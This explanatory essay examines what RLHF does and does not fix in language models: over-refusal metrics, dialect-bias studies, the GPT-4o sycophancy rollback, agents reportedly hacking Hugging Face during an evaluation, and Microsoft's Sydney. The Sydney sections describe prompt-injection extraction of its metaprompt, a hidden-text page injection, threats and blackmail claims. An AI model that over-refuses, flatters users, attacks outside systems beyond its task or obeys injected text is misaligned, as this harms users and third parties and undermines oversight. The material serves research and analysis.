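A model that refused everything would score as perfectly safe on most of these tests. Anthropic's overcautious early assistants tended toward this behavior. During training, one assistant's harmlessness score rose to the top end of the range in the comparison data, while its helpfulness score stayed in the ordinary range. The team expected such an assistant to be very difficult to attack, but not very useful.

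Over-refusal matters more when harmful requests are rare. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 requests are harmful. One assistant refuses 95% of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones, while a second refuses 99% and 10%. On average, the second assistant refuses 0.4 more harmful requests and about 89 more harmless ones. A test made up only of harmful requests would rank the second assistant higher. To detect over-refusal, a test also needs harmless requests that look suspicious, such as a novelist's question about poisons.

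Refusal rates also don't distinguish between kinds of refusal. "I can't answer that" gets the same score as the reply Anthropic's "hostage negotiator" would give. A scorer that looks for an apology at the start could also count an answer as a refusal even if it contains harmful details further on. Ganguli and colleagues avoided some of these problems by keeping the worst answer in each conversation, which would catch an assistant that gave harmful help first and refused later.

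Comparisons with base models can also mislead, because a failure to answer can count as safe. On the shoplifting question, GPT-3 would pass and InstructGPT would fail a test that penalized usable advice, but both would fail a test that required a refusal. Post-training that teaches a model to answer can therefore seem to make it more harmful.

Toxicity scores have a different weakness in that they can miss dangerous advice, which is often polite. When Ji and colleagues ran existing classifiers on their labelled answers, Perspective API flagged only 11% of the unsafe ones, and OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 5%. Llama Guard 2, which was built to judge the safety of conversations, flagged 87%. The researchers used their own labels, and another team might have labelled some answers differently, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap. A drop in toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts is therefore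 good evidence that a model has become less abusive, but very weak evidence that it has stopped giving dangerous help.

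## Bias and other harms that RLHF left in place or added

Raters can overlook some harms and may even like answers that contain them, so after RLHF a model can refuse dangerous requests more often while other harms stay the same or get worse.

### Five measures after each training stage

In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li and colleagues measured agreement with stereotypes and four other properties at each training stage. They trained three Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on about 100,000 of Anthropic's comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness.

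| Measure | Overall change | Where the change came from |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of continuations | Negligible | Slight rise in SFT, slight fall in PPO and DPO |
| Agreement with stereotypes | Up 150% | Mostly SFT |
| Failure to recognise wrong acts | Down 31% | SFT, then PPO and DPO |
| Accuracy on TruthfulQA | Down 25% | Mostly SFT |
| Disclosure of private details | Up 12% | Mostly PPO and DPO |

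The percentages are relative changes, averaged over the four models and both preference methods. For example, the models failed to recognise a wrong act 56.8% of the time before post-training, 38.3% after PPO and 40.3% after DPO.

Li and colleagues attribute the small rise in toxicity after SFT, and the small fall after PPO and DPO, to how each method uses the preference data. Perspective API flagged 5.7% of the answers that raters had chosen and 8.6% of those they had rejected. SFT trained the models to imitate the chosen answers, including the toxic ones. PPO and DPO also used the contrast with the rejected answers, which were more often toxic, so they pushed toxicity down. However, both changes were probably within the margin of error.

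One proposed explanation for the rise in agreement with stereotypes is that the helpfulness comparisons taught the models to agree with users, a tendency known as sycophancy. If so, the rise may not mean that the models became more prejudiced. The test lets them answer only yes or no.

This also casts doubt on the improvement in ethics. The ethics test asks whether an action is morally wrong, and all 983 actions in it are wrong, so "yes" is always the correct answer. A model that just became more inclined to say yes would look more ethical on this test, as well as more prejudiced on the prejudice test. Adding some actions that aren't wrong to the ethics test would show how much of the improvement is real.

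In the privacy test, researchers give the model personal details, such as a phone number, tell it to keep them private and then ask for them. Li and colleagues think the models disclosed more after PPO and DPO because the comparisons had rewarded them for complying with the user's latest request. Preference training, rather than SFT, seems to have added this harm.

Li and colleagues studied small models trained on one general-purpose dataset. They expect similar trends in larger models, but note that the developers of GPT-4 and Llama 2 used private data with additional safety labels. The study is therefore better evidence about training on general preferences than about RLHF with data chosen to prevent a particular harm.

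### Tracing the changes to training examples

Li and colleagues also tried to find out which training examples were responsible. Retraining the model without each example in turn would be far too expensive, so they estimated the effect of each one with an influence function:

*I*(*z*, *z*′) = −∇*L*(*z*′)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

Here *z* is a training example, *z*′ is a test example, and *L* is the model's loss. The gradient ∇*L* gives the direction of parameter change that raises the loss fastest. *H* is a matrix that describes how the training loss curves around the trained model's parameters. The result estimates how the loss on *z*′ would change if *z* had slightly more weight in training. If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on *z* also reduces the loss on *z*′, and the influence is negative.

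The matrix has a row and a column for every parameter, so no one can compute it exactly for a model with billions of them. Li and colleagues used an approximation instead. It works best when training has changed few parameters, so they compressed each layer's changes into a much smaller form. For PPO, they traced influence on the reward model's scores instead of on the assistant. They then rescaled the results to between −1 and 1 and reversed the sign, so that a positive score means an example pushed the model in the direction it moved.

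The scores varied by model and by stage. The average score for SFT's effect on the largest Pythia model's truthfulness was only 0.021, because a small number of examples accounted for most of the change. If that is right, a developer might undo much of the damage by removing a few examples. Li and colleagues also picked out conversations that looked likely to do harm, and the scores mostly matched their expectations. But they didn't retrain the models without those conversations, so they haven't shown that removing them would help.

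Another possible cause they mention is that post-training makes a model's output less varied. They measured this with perplexity, which is lower when text is more predictable to the model. The LLaMA model's perplexity on its own continuations fell from 6.38 to 6.10 after SFT and to 5.72 after PPO. When the preferred answer is bad, a less varied model will give it more consistently.

### Judging people by their dialect

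OpenAI's post-training seems to have reduced openly stated stereotypes. For instance, violent completions about Muslims were common in GPT-3 but rare in InstructGPT. But a model that no longer expresses a prejudice can still treat people differently because of it.

*Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) looks for this kind of prejudice with the matched guise, a method from linguistics. In the original version, people hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers' character. Hofmann and colleagues instead gave language models tweets in African American English (AAE) or Standardized American English (SAE), without mentioning race in the prompt. One tweet, about waking from a bad dream, reads "they be feelin too real" in AAE and "they feel too real" in SAE.

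A typical prompt was "A person who says" followed by the tweet and the words "tends to be". The researchers compared the probability of various adjectives after each version. The association of an adjective *x* with AAE is the average over the texts of

log [ *P*(*x* | AAE text) / *P*(*x* | SAE text) ]

A positive value means that the model assigns the adjective a higher probability for the AAE speaker. The researchers used 2,019 AAE tweets with SAE translations. They also used unrelated tweets in the two dialects, since speakers of different dialects often write about different things. Results from the two sets were similar overall.

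Researchers tested 12 models for their associations with speakers of African American English (AAE). The adjectives that GPT-4 linked most strongly to AAE speakers were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the researchers asked GPT-4 directly about African Americans, its top adjectives were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". The models' associations with AAE were closest to the stereotypes that Americans reported in a 1933 study, but were even more negative.

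*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), the version of the study published in *Nature*, reports further tests with Appalachian English and text containing random errors. It concludes that a general dislike of non-standard writing could not adequately explain the results.

Dialect also affected hypothetical decisions. The models associated AAE speakers less with jobs in general, especially jobs such as professor, psychologist and economist. The jobs they associated most strongly with AAE included cook, soldier and guard. Across occupations, the association with AAE accounted for about 19% of the variation in prestige.

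In an invented trial where the defendant's tweet was the only evidence, the models chose conviction 68.7% of the time when the tweet was in AAE and 62.1% when it was in SAE. When the prompt said the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose death over life imprisonment 27.7% of the time for AAE and 22.8% for SAE. These figures show that dialect alone can change a model's choice, but they don't predict how often a real system would produce an unjust verdict, because no court would decide a case this way.

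Ten of the 12 models were not trained on human feedback, so the averages are mainly evidence about pretraining. But GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were trained with RLHF, followed the same pattern in both trials.

Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 to look at human feedback more directly. In the table, strength is how strongly the model links stereotypical adjectives to African Americans or to AAE speakers. Favourability is the average rating of the model's top five adjectives, from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

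| Measure | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Strength, asked about African Americans | 0.135 | −0.119 |
| Favourability, asked about African Americans | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Strength, judged from dialect | 0.153 | 0.187 |
| Favourability, judged from dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 |

GPT-3.5 described African Americans much more favourably than GPT-3 did, while neither change in the dialect results was statistically significant. The study's claim that human feedback widens the gap between open and hidden stereotypes is therefore correct, but the gap widened because the open stereotypes became more favourable. Hofmann and colleagues also write that models trained with human feedback show stronger hidden prejudice. This comparison doesn't establish that, but it doesn't rule it out either, because each significance test seems to have used only 18 measurements.

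The comparison is also not a clean test of RLHF. GPT-3.5 had SFT as well, and its pretraining may have differed from GPT-3's.

Model size may produce some of the same pattern. Li and colleagues cite *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) for the finding that models trained with RLHF, especially larger ones, tend to express stronger political views and racial biases. Separating the effects of size and RLHF requires base models of each size. Hofmann and colleagues found that larger models had less open prejudice but more hidden prejudice. They pooled different model families in each size group, so size may not be the only cause of this difference, but RLHF probably isn't the only reason models openly state less prejudice.

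Hofmann and colleagues suggest that the hidden prejudice survives because developers don't look for it. Developers can recognise an openly racist sentence and filter it out of the pretraining text or mark it down in a comparison. But a rater who sees one answer at a time can't tell that the model would have recommended a better job to someone who wrote in another dialect.

### Dialect bias in newer models

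Later studies have found similar bias in more recent assistants. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model rate the same 2,019 pairs of tweets on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. All three models rated the SAE versions more favourably. When the models rated one tweet at a time, most differences were small to moderate, and the largest were for traits such as "articulation" and "incoherence". Ratings of these traits are partly judgements about the writing, so they are weaker evidence of racial prejudice than a link between dialect and crime.

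The differences grew when the models saw both versions together. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect size rose by about 52%. For example, a test that scores each job applicant separately could underestimate the bias of a model used to rank them.

Kondapally and colleagues also found that naming the dialect often increased the bias when the tweets appeared side by side, which they present as contradicting Hofmann and colleagues. But Hofmann and colleagues asked the models about African Americans in general, whereas Kondapally and colleagues showed them the tweets with a dialect label. A model may have learned to praise a group when asked about it without learning to rate text by its members fairly.

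To reduce dialect bias in Llama-3.1-8B, researchers trained it to give each tweet in African American English the score it had given the Standard American English version. This narrowed the gap between the two dialects' scores for some traits but widened it for others, and the benefit was less reliable when the model compared tweets directly.

The bias also appears in decisions about housing. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tested ten open models, some base and some instruction-tuned, on whether a speaker would make a good tenant, neighbour or roommate. On average, the models gave negative adjectives about 17% more probability after a sentence in African American English than after its standard equivalent. They also penalised Nigerian Pidgin, most strikingly by associating its speakers with the word "foreign" when judging them as neighbours.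 Negative adjectives were less probable after standard Nigerian English than after standard American English.

These effects were small, only modestly larger than the score changes Abdullah and Orji found when they replaced the dialect with something trivial, such as whether a person likes red or blue. The models also sometimes raised the probability of opposites, such as "loud" and "quiet" for speakers of Nigerian Pidgin, which doesn't fit a consistent stereotype. Part of the effect may come from how unfamiliar the text is, since the two dialects the models penalised were also the ones they predicted least well.

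Neither study compares assistants with their own base models, so they show that the bias remains after post-training but not whether post-training changed it. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) makes that comparison, using a task where the model assigns the words "black" and "white" to negative and positive words. An unbiased model would assign "black" to the negative words half the time. The base model did so 64.1% of the time and the aligned version 91.4%, even though alignment had reduced openly stated bias.

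The paper proposes that the aligned model treats "black" and "white" as colours when the context is ambiguous, so what it learned about avoiding racism doesn't apply. When the prompt made race clear with racial names, the rate fell to 38.5%. The 91.4% may therefore partly reflect the use of black as a symbol for bad things, and it would be wrong to read it as the model's level of racial prejudice. The result still shows that training a model to avoid a harm in clear cases can leave it less careful in ambiguous ones.

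Preference training can also add dialect bias through the reward model. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) compared reward models' scores for texts in African American Language and in mainstream English. The reward models predicted human preferences about 4% less accurately for the African American Language texts and often scored them lower than the mainstream versions. An assistant trained against such a reward model would learn to avoid the dialect in its own answers, but it might not learn to judge the dialect's speakers more harshly, which is a different harm.

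### When raters prefer agreement

Raters like answers that agree with them, so RLHF can make a model more sycophantic even if the raters don't want flattery and don't notice that they are rewarding it.

The effect also appeared in ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models, much more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April, changed the system prompt on 27 April to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

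Among other changes, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. To see how this can happen, suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 1 point and a flattering answer 0, while user ratings do the reverse. If the main signal has 70% of the weight, the honest answer scores 0.7 and the flattering one 0.3. If its weight falls to 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.6 to 0.4, even though the points each signal gives have not changed.

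OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no experiment that removed only the user ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and OpenAI thinks each change may have contributed. But the company describes these updates as new rounds of post-training on a pretrained model, so pretraining is unlikely to explain behaviour that appeared with one update and disappeared when OpenAI withdrew it.

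OpenAI's tests before release didn't catch the problem. Its safety tests mostly covered harm by malicious users, and it had no test for sycophancy that could stop a release. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results. The trial measured the same kind of approval that the new reward encouraged, so it was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy.

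OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the rollback, acknowledges that trying to make a model useful or supportive can have unintended side effects. For example, a supportive reply to someone who is angry at a relative may make the quarrel worse. The reply needn't contain a toxic word or answer a forbidden request, so it would pass most of the tests developers use to measure harmlessness.

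### Harmful actions by agents

All of these results concern what models write. Developers now also use models as agents, which run programs and take other actions over many steps. An agent can do serious damage without writing anything offensive.

During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the hack as a coordinated effort lasting several days. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI for a total of six days to study the agents' behaviour. They concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the evaluation scored them.

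The agents ran on post-trained models, so whatever harmlessness training they had received didn't prevent the attack. A model that rarely gives harmful answers in chat can therefore still be unsafe as an agent. In a chat, the harmful request usually comes from the user, and the model can refuse it. No one had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, so they had to recognise for themselves that a step towards their goal would harm someone outside the evaluation.

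The incident is much harder to interpret as evidence about RLHF. Training on chat answers may not carry over well to long sequences of actions, or later reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results may have weakened its effect. This later training rewards success, so a harmful method that works scores the same as a harmless one unless the reward also counts harm. The agents' apparent interest in the scoring fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. The setting may also have mattered, because an agent in a cybersecurity evaluation is supposed to attack some computers, and the evaluation would be useless if the agent refused all hacking.

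METR has called for independent investigations that could distinguish between these possibilities. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to check whether they can trace such misbehaviour to particular reinforcement-learning runs, and whether a developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR expects a full investigation could take weeks or months.

One way to find out would be to run the same evaluation on the model before and after each training stage. Results from the earliest versions would be hard to interpret, though, because a base model would probably be too poor an agent to carry out a long attack.

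## Microsoft's Sydney and how it was trained

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot, which its developers had called Sydney, to its Bing search engine. Within days it had threatened several users and told a journalist to leave his wife. Accounts of Sydney's training conflict, but people often cite it as a rare public look at a powerful model without RLHF. If it was one, its behavior would be good evidence that RLHF supplies much of an assistant's restraint. But unusual instructions, access to live search results and, in some cases, very long conversations with people trying to provoke it may also have affected its behavior.

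### Tests in India and the launch

Microsoft had used the name Sydney since late 2020 for chatbot experiments in India. Mikhail Parakhin, an executive on the Bing team, wrote on Twitter that the first version ran on an older model called Turing-Megatron and that the company had improved it gradually. In late 2022 Microsoft began testing a version built on an early GPT-4.

The hostility appeared before the launch. On 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a user posting as Deepa Gupta complained about the chatbot on Microsoft's support forum. In the exchange Gupta posted, the chatbot called the user "either desperate or delusional" after the user asked to speak to Sydney's creator. When Gupta threatened to report it, the chatbot replied that nobody would listen. Parakhin later wrote that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with no negative feedback of this type.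 If Gupta's post is genuine, his team apparently never saw the complaint.

Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, later testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud* reports that she criticised the launch of certain ChatGPT test versions in India, through the partnership with Microsoft, without initial approval from safety staff or the board. She was probably referring to the GPT-4 tests. Her testimony is about approval and doesn't show how the model was trained.

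Microsoft opened the new Bing to a limited group of users on 7 February 2023. At the time, it said only that the chatbot used a next-generation OpenAI model. After OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March, Microsoft confirmed that this was the model.

### What users saw in February 2023

On 8 February a Stanford student, Kevin Liu, got the chatbot to reveal its metaprompt, Microsoft's name for the system prompt. He used prompt injection, in which a user types instructions that override the operator's. The metaprompt called the chatbot Sydney but instructed it to identify itself as Bing Search and keep the name Sydney secret. Another user, Marvin von Hagen, did the same the next day and posted the results on Twitter. Microsoft confirmed to *The Verge* that the instructions were genuine.

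Five days later von Hagen asked the chatbot what it thought of him. It searched the web, found his post and called him a "potential threat to my integrity and confidentiality". It added that its rules mattered more than not harming him.

More examples followed quickly. The programmer Simon Willison's timeline in *Notes from Bing Chat* includes a 14 February *Ars Technica* article on how the chatbot reacted when users showed it the site's earlier report about it. The chatbot told an editor at *The Verge* that it had spied on one of its developers, fallen in love with him and murdered him. It told the philosopher Seth Lazar that it could blackmail and hack him, though it had no means of carrying out its threats. It also tried to convince another user that the year was still 2022.

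The most famous conversation was a two-hour exchange on the evening of 14 February with Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist. A year later, Roose called it an accidental first date (Roose, in *What happened next when a chatbot told me to leave my wife*). The chatbot wrote that it loved him, that he didn't love his wife, and that he should be with it instead.

Some users had provoked these replies. Roose had asked about the darkest fantasies of Sydney's "shadow self". When the analyst Ben Thompson, who published his exchange in Stratechery, told Sydney that it was a bad assistant, it replied with a question about why he was a bad researcher. But other people reported defensive replies to harmless questions, including one about ASCII art. Nobody outside Microsoft can tell how common such replies were, because people post the conversations that surprise them.

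Ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited each session to five turns, each consisting of one message and one reply. It also made the chatbot end conversations when users asked about its feelings. It later gradually raised the limit to 30 turns.

These measures hid Sydney without removing it. A website called Bring Sydney Back contained a message in an invisible font colour, and the chatbot read the message as part of the page. The message overrode the metaprompt, and Sydney returned.

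Sydney had little in common with Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016. Users manipulated Tay into making racist statements and denying the Holocaust, and Microsoft took it offline. Tay predated OpenAI's first GPT model by two years, so it doesn't show what large-scale pretraining contributes to a chatbot's behaviour.

### The argument that Sydney had no RLHF

Soon after the launch, the writer Gwern Branwen proposed an explanation online. He suggested that Sydney was a GPT-4 model that Microsoft had hurriedly fine-tuned on sample dialogues, and perhaps on old chatbot data and instruction-following examples, without RLHF. Even on this account, Sydney had gone through SFT and had a metaprompt, so it wasn't an untreated base model.

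Branwen's first argument was about time and access. ChatGPT had been public for only about ten weeks, and RLHF is much harder to set up than SFT. He also thought OpenAI was unlikely to have shared its feedback data or RLHF code.

The deadline was probably less tight than that. Branwen notes that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, described seeing the model in the summer of 2022, which would have given the company about six months. OpenAI could also have done some of the post-training before handing the model over. The early GPT-4 that OpenAI's outside testers examined from August 2022 had already been fine-tuned to follow instructions, though it is unclear whether Microsoft received the same version.

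Branwen also points to how the conversations went wrong. A model that has had only SFT has learned from good dialogues, so once it writes one strange reply, the conversation no longer resembles its training examples. The next reply is then less reliable and may be even stranger. Reinforcement learning can also penalise the model's own bad replies. Branwen thinks this difference explains why ChatGPT tended to return to its usual manner after an odd turn while Sydney got worse.

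The two methods do differ in this way, but RLHF would not necessarily have prevented the problem. The reward has to cover long, hostile conversations, and if raters mostly see short ones, the model gets little practice at recovering.

Sydney also repeated phrases and sentence patterns, as base models often do. However, others in the online debate replied that two earlier models without RLHF, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA, did not repeat themselves this way. If they are right, careful SFT can prevent repetition, and Sydney's repetition points to poor training more than to missing RLHF. Sydney's readiness to argue with users fits Branwen's account better, since human raters tend to reward agreement.

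Branwen also relied on how Microsoft's staff described their work, including what they left out. At the launch, Sarah Bird, who led responsible-AI engineering for the model, said Microsoft was working with OpenAI to improve its behaviour "through fine-tuning". Her team had the model play a hostile user in thousands of simulated conversations with Bing, then had it label the results using guidelines written for human experts. She described this in some detail without mentioning RLHF. But many people in the field use "fine-tuning" for any further training, including reinforcement learning, so her wording fits either account.

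Branwen considered a later *Wall Street Journal* report further proof. In 2023, Tom Dotan and Deepa Seetharaman reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had advised Microsoft to move more slowly. OpenAI's team warned about releasing a chatbot based on an unreleased GPT-4 without more training, and said it would take time to reduce inaccurate or bizarre responses.

That report is good evidence that OpenAI considered the model unfinished, but weaker evidence about what was missing. "More training" could mean RLHF, better SFT, or a second round of RLHF after a poor first one. Branwen has written that Microsoft's confirmation that Sydney used GPT-4 proved him right, but Microsoft did not confirm that the model lacked RLHF.

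### The evidence that Microsoft used RLHF

Charles Duhigg's December 2023 account in the *New Yorker* directly contradicts Branwen. Duhigg describes a Microsoft tester who told GPT-4 to play a sexual predator talking to a twelve-year-old. The model did this alarmingly well, and Bird ordered new safeguards. Hundreds of workers then asked Microsoft's version of GPT-4 questions, including borderline ones about sex and children. For each question, they chose the better of two answers, and the model learned from hundreds of thousands of these choices. Duhigg calls this method RLHF.

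Duhigg does not make clear when the workers made their comparisons. If they made them before February 2023, Sydney had been through RLHF. If Microsoft added RLHF after the public failure, Duhigg's account and Branwen's could both be true.

Branwen says he doesn't know how to resolve the conflict. He suspects that Duhigg's sources at Microsoft blurred the order of events and were describing safety work done after Sydney's release. He also accepts that he may be wrong and that Microsoft may have used RLHF, but so badly that nobody noticed.

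On 1 March 2023, three weeks after the launch, Parakhin posted that Bing's new choice of conversation styles involved "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models" as well as different prompts. Three weeks is very little time to do RLHF from scratch, so either Microsoft or OpenAI had probably begun that work before the launch, even if the version that threatened von Hagen hadn't benefited from it. Branwen reads the post as a hint that RLHF was new, but Parakhin didn't say so.

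### Microsoft's published mitigations

Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023, last updated in April) is the most detailed official description. For each reply, the model received the user's message, the recent conversation, the metaprompt and the top search results. Microsoft used the metaprompt to align replies with its principles, and the search results to keep them factual, which it calls grounding.

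Bing used classifiers to detect harmful content in searches, messages and replies. When one flagged something, Bing could withhold the reply, change the subject or send the user to ordinary search results. Microsoft also required users to sign in, released the product gradually and limited the number of turns. It said the turn limit was a response to "conversational drift", in which very long sessions could produce repetitive or unhelpful replies, or replies in the wrong tone.

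None of these measures trains the model on people's preferences, but that is only weak evidence for Branwen's view. Microsoft was describing what it had built around OpenAI's model, and it also left out the RLHF-trained models that Parakhin had mentioned a month earlier.

Microsoft's examples of problematic output include violence, self-harm, hateful speech and help with illegal activity. Its new measurements covered harms such as jailbreaks, harmful content and unsupported claims. Sydney's declaration of love to a married man fits none of these categories well. Parakhin wrote that the users' line of attack was a surprise because his team had concentrated on accuracy, security and the company's responsible-AI issues.

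### What each explanation would imply

If Sydney had no RLHF, its behavior would suggest that a capable base model can easily produce hostile characters, and that teaching it to chat with SFT and giving it a system prompt can fail to prevent this. It wouldn't show that only RLHF can prevent it, since Olmo 3 gave its fewest unsafe answers straight after SFT. Sydney's developers may have chosen worse SFT examples.

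If Microsoft did use RLHF, what the raters saw may explain Sydney's behavior. Workers who compare single answers to questions about contraception can train a model to handle those questions carefully, but their comparisons do little to train it to stay calm forty minutes into an argument about its own rules. RLHF would then have improved one kind of harmlessness in Sydney and left another almost unchanged. Duhigg's description and Microsoft's list of harms both fit this explanation well, though neither establishes it.

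Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the field, suggested in an essay republished by Communications of the ACM that Microsoft may have applied RLHF developed for an earlier model to a newer one, and that it may not have worked. This is plausible in principle, because the same RLHF can work much less well on a different base model. But Marcus was guessing, as was the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, whose list of possible explanations he was extending. Narayanan suggested, among other things, that Microsoft may have switched off a filter during the limited release to learn what could go wrong, or may have expected prompting to be enough.

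A third kind of explanation focuses less on training than on how people used the model. Microsoft said after the first week that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model, and that it sometimes copied the user's tone. Parakhin explained more technically that if a user wrote rude or strange messages for several turns, the model could fail to distinguish the user's messages from its own. It would then predict the user's next message instead of answering, and so continue the quarrel.

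On the persona view, a conversation's length would matter because the model's own replies become part of the text it continues. Suppose the odds that its character is hostile start at 1 to 999, and each tense exchange is twice as likely with a hostile character as with a polite one. The odds then double with each tense exchange. The probability of a hostile character is about 3% after five exchanges and about 50% after ten. After 15, the odds are 33 to 1 in favor of a hostile character. These numbers are invented, but they show how a five-turn limit could work without any change to the model.

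They also suggest that if RLHF made the hostile character ten times rarer at the start, a user would need only three or four more tense exchanges to reach the same point. To do better, training would have to change how the model responds to the quarrel, for instance by teaching it not to treat a user's insult as evidence that the assistant is hostile.

The threat to von Hagen apparently followed a simple question about him, with no two-hour build-up, so long conversations can't be the whole explanation. The metaprompt and the search results probably mattered more there. The metaprompt gave the chatbot rules to protect, and the search results identified von Hagen as someone who had exposed them. When Thompson talked to the chatbot for Stratechery, it called its rules "confidential and permanent" and asked him not to try to change them. A model that continues text plausibly might well produce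 an angry character from a prompt that combines secret rules with someone who has exposed them.

Sydney's search results also came to include news articles about its outbursts, so anyone who asked Sydney about itself could end up giving the model a description of an unstable chatbot to continue. Press coverage may have made an existing tendency worse, but it can't have caused the outbursts in Gupta's post, which came more than two months before the launch.

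These explanations are compatible. Most likely, Microsoft released an early GPT-4 with some SFT and either no RLHF or RLHF aimed at other harms, and long chats, the metaprompt and search then brought out behaviour its training hadn't dealt with. The public evidence doesn't show whether the model had any RLHF.

### Why ChatGPT is a poor comparison

Much of the case against Sydney's training comes from comparing it with ChatGPT. Both assistants were based on OpenAI models and had millions of people interested in breaking them, but users found it very hard to get ChatGPT to threaten them unless they asked it to play a villain. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT with RLHF, so the obvious difference seems to be that Sydney lacked it.

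But the ChatGPT of February 2023 ran on GPT-3.5, while Sydney ran on an early GPT-4. A stronger base model can keep up a character more convincingly and pick up more from hints in the prompt, so it might have been more prone to this behaviour before any further training. Branwen himself cites Perez and colleagues' finding that larger models, when they speak as an assistant, more often express a wish to preserve themselves. If that explains some of Sydney's hostility, then the base model was partly responsible, and the contrast with ChatGPT overstates what RLHF contributed. Perez and colleagues found the same pattern in models with more RLHF, which counts somewhat against the argument that RLHF would have prevented Sydney's hostility.

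ChatGPT also had no live search at the time, so it couldn't look up a user and find that he had published its instructions. It had a different system prompt and different SFT examples.

The GPT-4 that OpenAI released in March 2023 is a somewhat better comparison. It had been through RLHF, and it never became known for threatening people. However, Microsoft had used an earlier version, with its own metaprompt and search. Bing's later behaviour is also inconclusive. Branwen observes that Microsoft eventually replaced Sydney with a model that acted much more as if it had been through RLHF, but by then Microsoft had also shortened conversations and rewritten the metaprompt.

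A proper test would compare two copies of the same early GPT-4, one trained with SFT and RLHF and the other with SFT alone, using the same metaprompt, search results and long conversations. Microsoft or OpenAI could perhaps still run this test if they have kept the models, but neither has published such a comparison.

### Sydney in later models

Journalists and users published a lot of text about Sydney, including long transcripts, and developers of later models collected it along with the rest of the web. Branwen argues in *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* (2024) that this made the character permanent, because Microsoft could change its own chatbot, but any model trained on enough web text would still learn who Sydney was and how it talked.

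The clearest example is the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024. On 2 August a Twitter user known as xlr8harder showed that it could imitate Sydney and produce a rant about Kevin Roose. Branwen considers this model especially likely to reproduce the character because it was large enough to memorize a good deal from its training text, Meta had collected that text recently, and no post-training had suppressed the character.

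Roose had noticed that chatbots could be hostile when users asked about him. His explanation is that they had learned to link his name with the end of Sydney. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, told him in an interview for The New York Times' *How Do You Change a Chatbot's Mind?* (2024) that a text from the internet is "memorialized in the language model" once the model has memorised it. Roose's explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by training a model without the articles about him and Sydney.

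In February 2024 users found prompts that made Microsoft Copilot, the renamed Bing Chat, threaten them and encourage suicide, and some announced that Sydney had returned. Microsoft replied that people had deliberately bypassed its safety filters. Branwen lists Copilot among the models that may have learned the Sydney character from published chats. But users could reportedly still reach the original model through Copilot's Creative Mode until August 2024, so some of them may have been talking to that model rather than to an imitation.

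Branwen expects the character to remain in post-trained assistants but to be hard to bring out. A user might need a prompt so elaborate that sceptics would say it had created the character. They would have a point, because a model can act out almost any character that a prompt describes in enough detail.

The Llama imitation doesn't help settle how Microsoft trained Sydney. Llama's base model could produce the character because its training data included text about Sydney, which the original model's didn't. The transcripts in newer models' training data also make the question harder to study. A researcher who gives a recent base model some SFT, a secretive metaprompt and a hostile user may well see something like Sydney, but couldn't easily tell whether the training had allowed the behavior or the model was reproducing what it had seen in the transcripts. A cleaner experiment would need a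 base model whose training text ends before February 2023, and few models that old are as capable as GPT-4.

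## What RLHF changes inside the model and how easily it is undone

If the Sydney character can survive inside post-trained assistants, as Branwen expects, other harmful tendencies could too. Post-training might remove them, or it might only make them appear much less often. An ordinary safety test can't distinguish these cases, because the model refuses either way. But if the tendencies are still there, an unusual prompt or further training can easily bring them back.

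An assistant has to know which medicines are dangerous together to warn people about them, so post-training isn't meant to remove all knowledge of dangerous things. It is less clear what happens to habits such as writing insults or helping anyone who asks, and researchers have looked inside models to find out. As a model processes text, it holds a long list of numbers for each token, called activations. Each layer takes this list as input and adds to it. Activations change with every input, unlike the model's parameters, which stay fixed after training.

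### Toxic components that survived DPO

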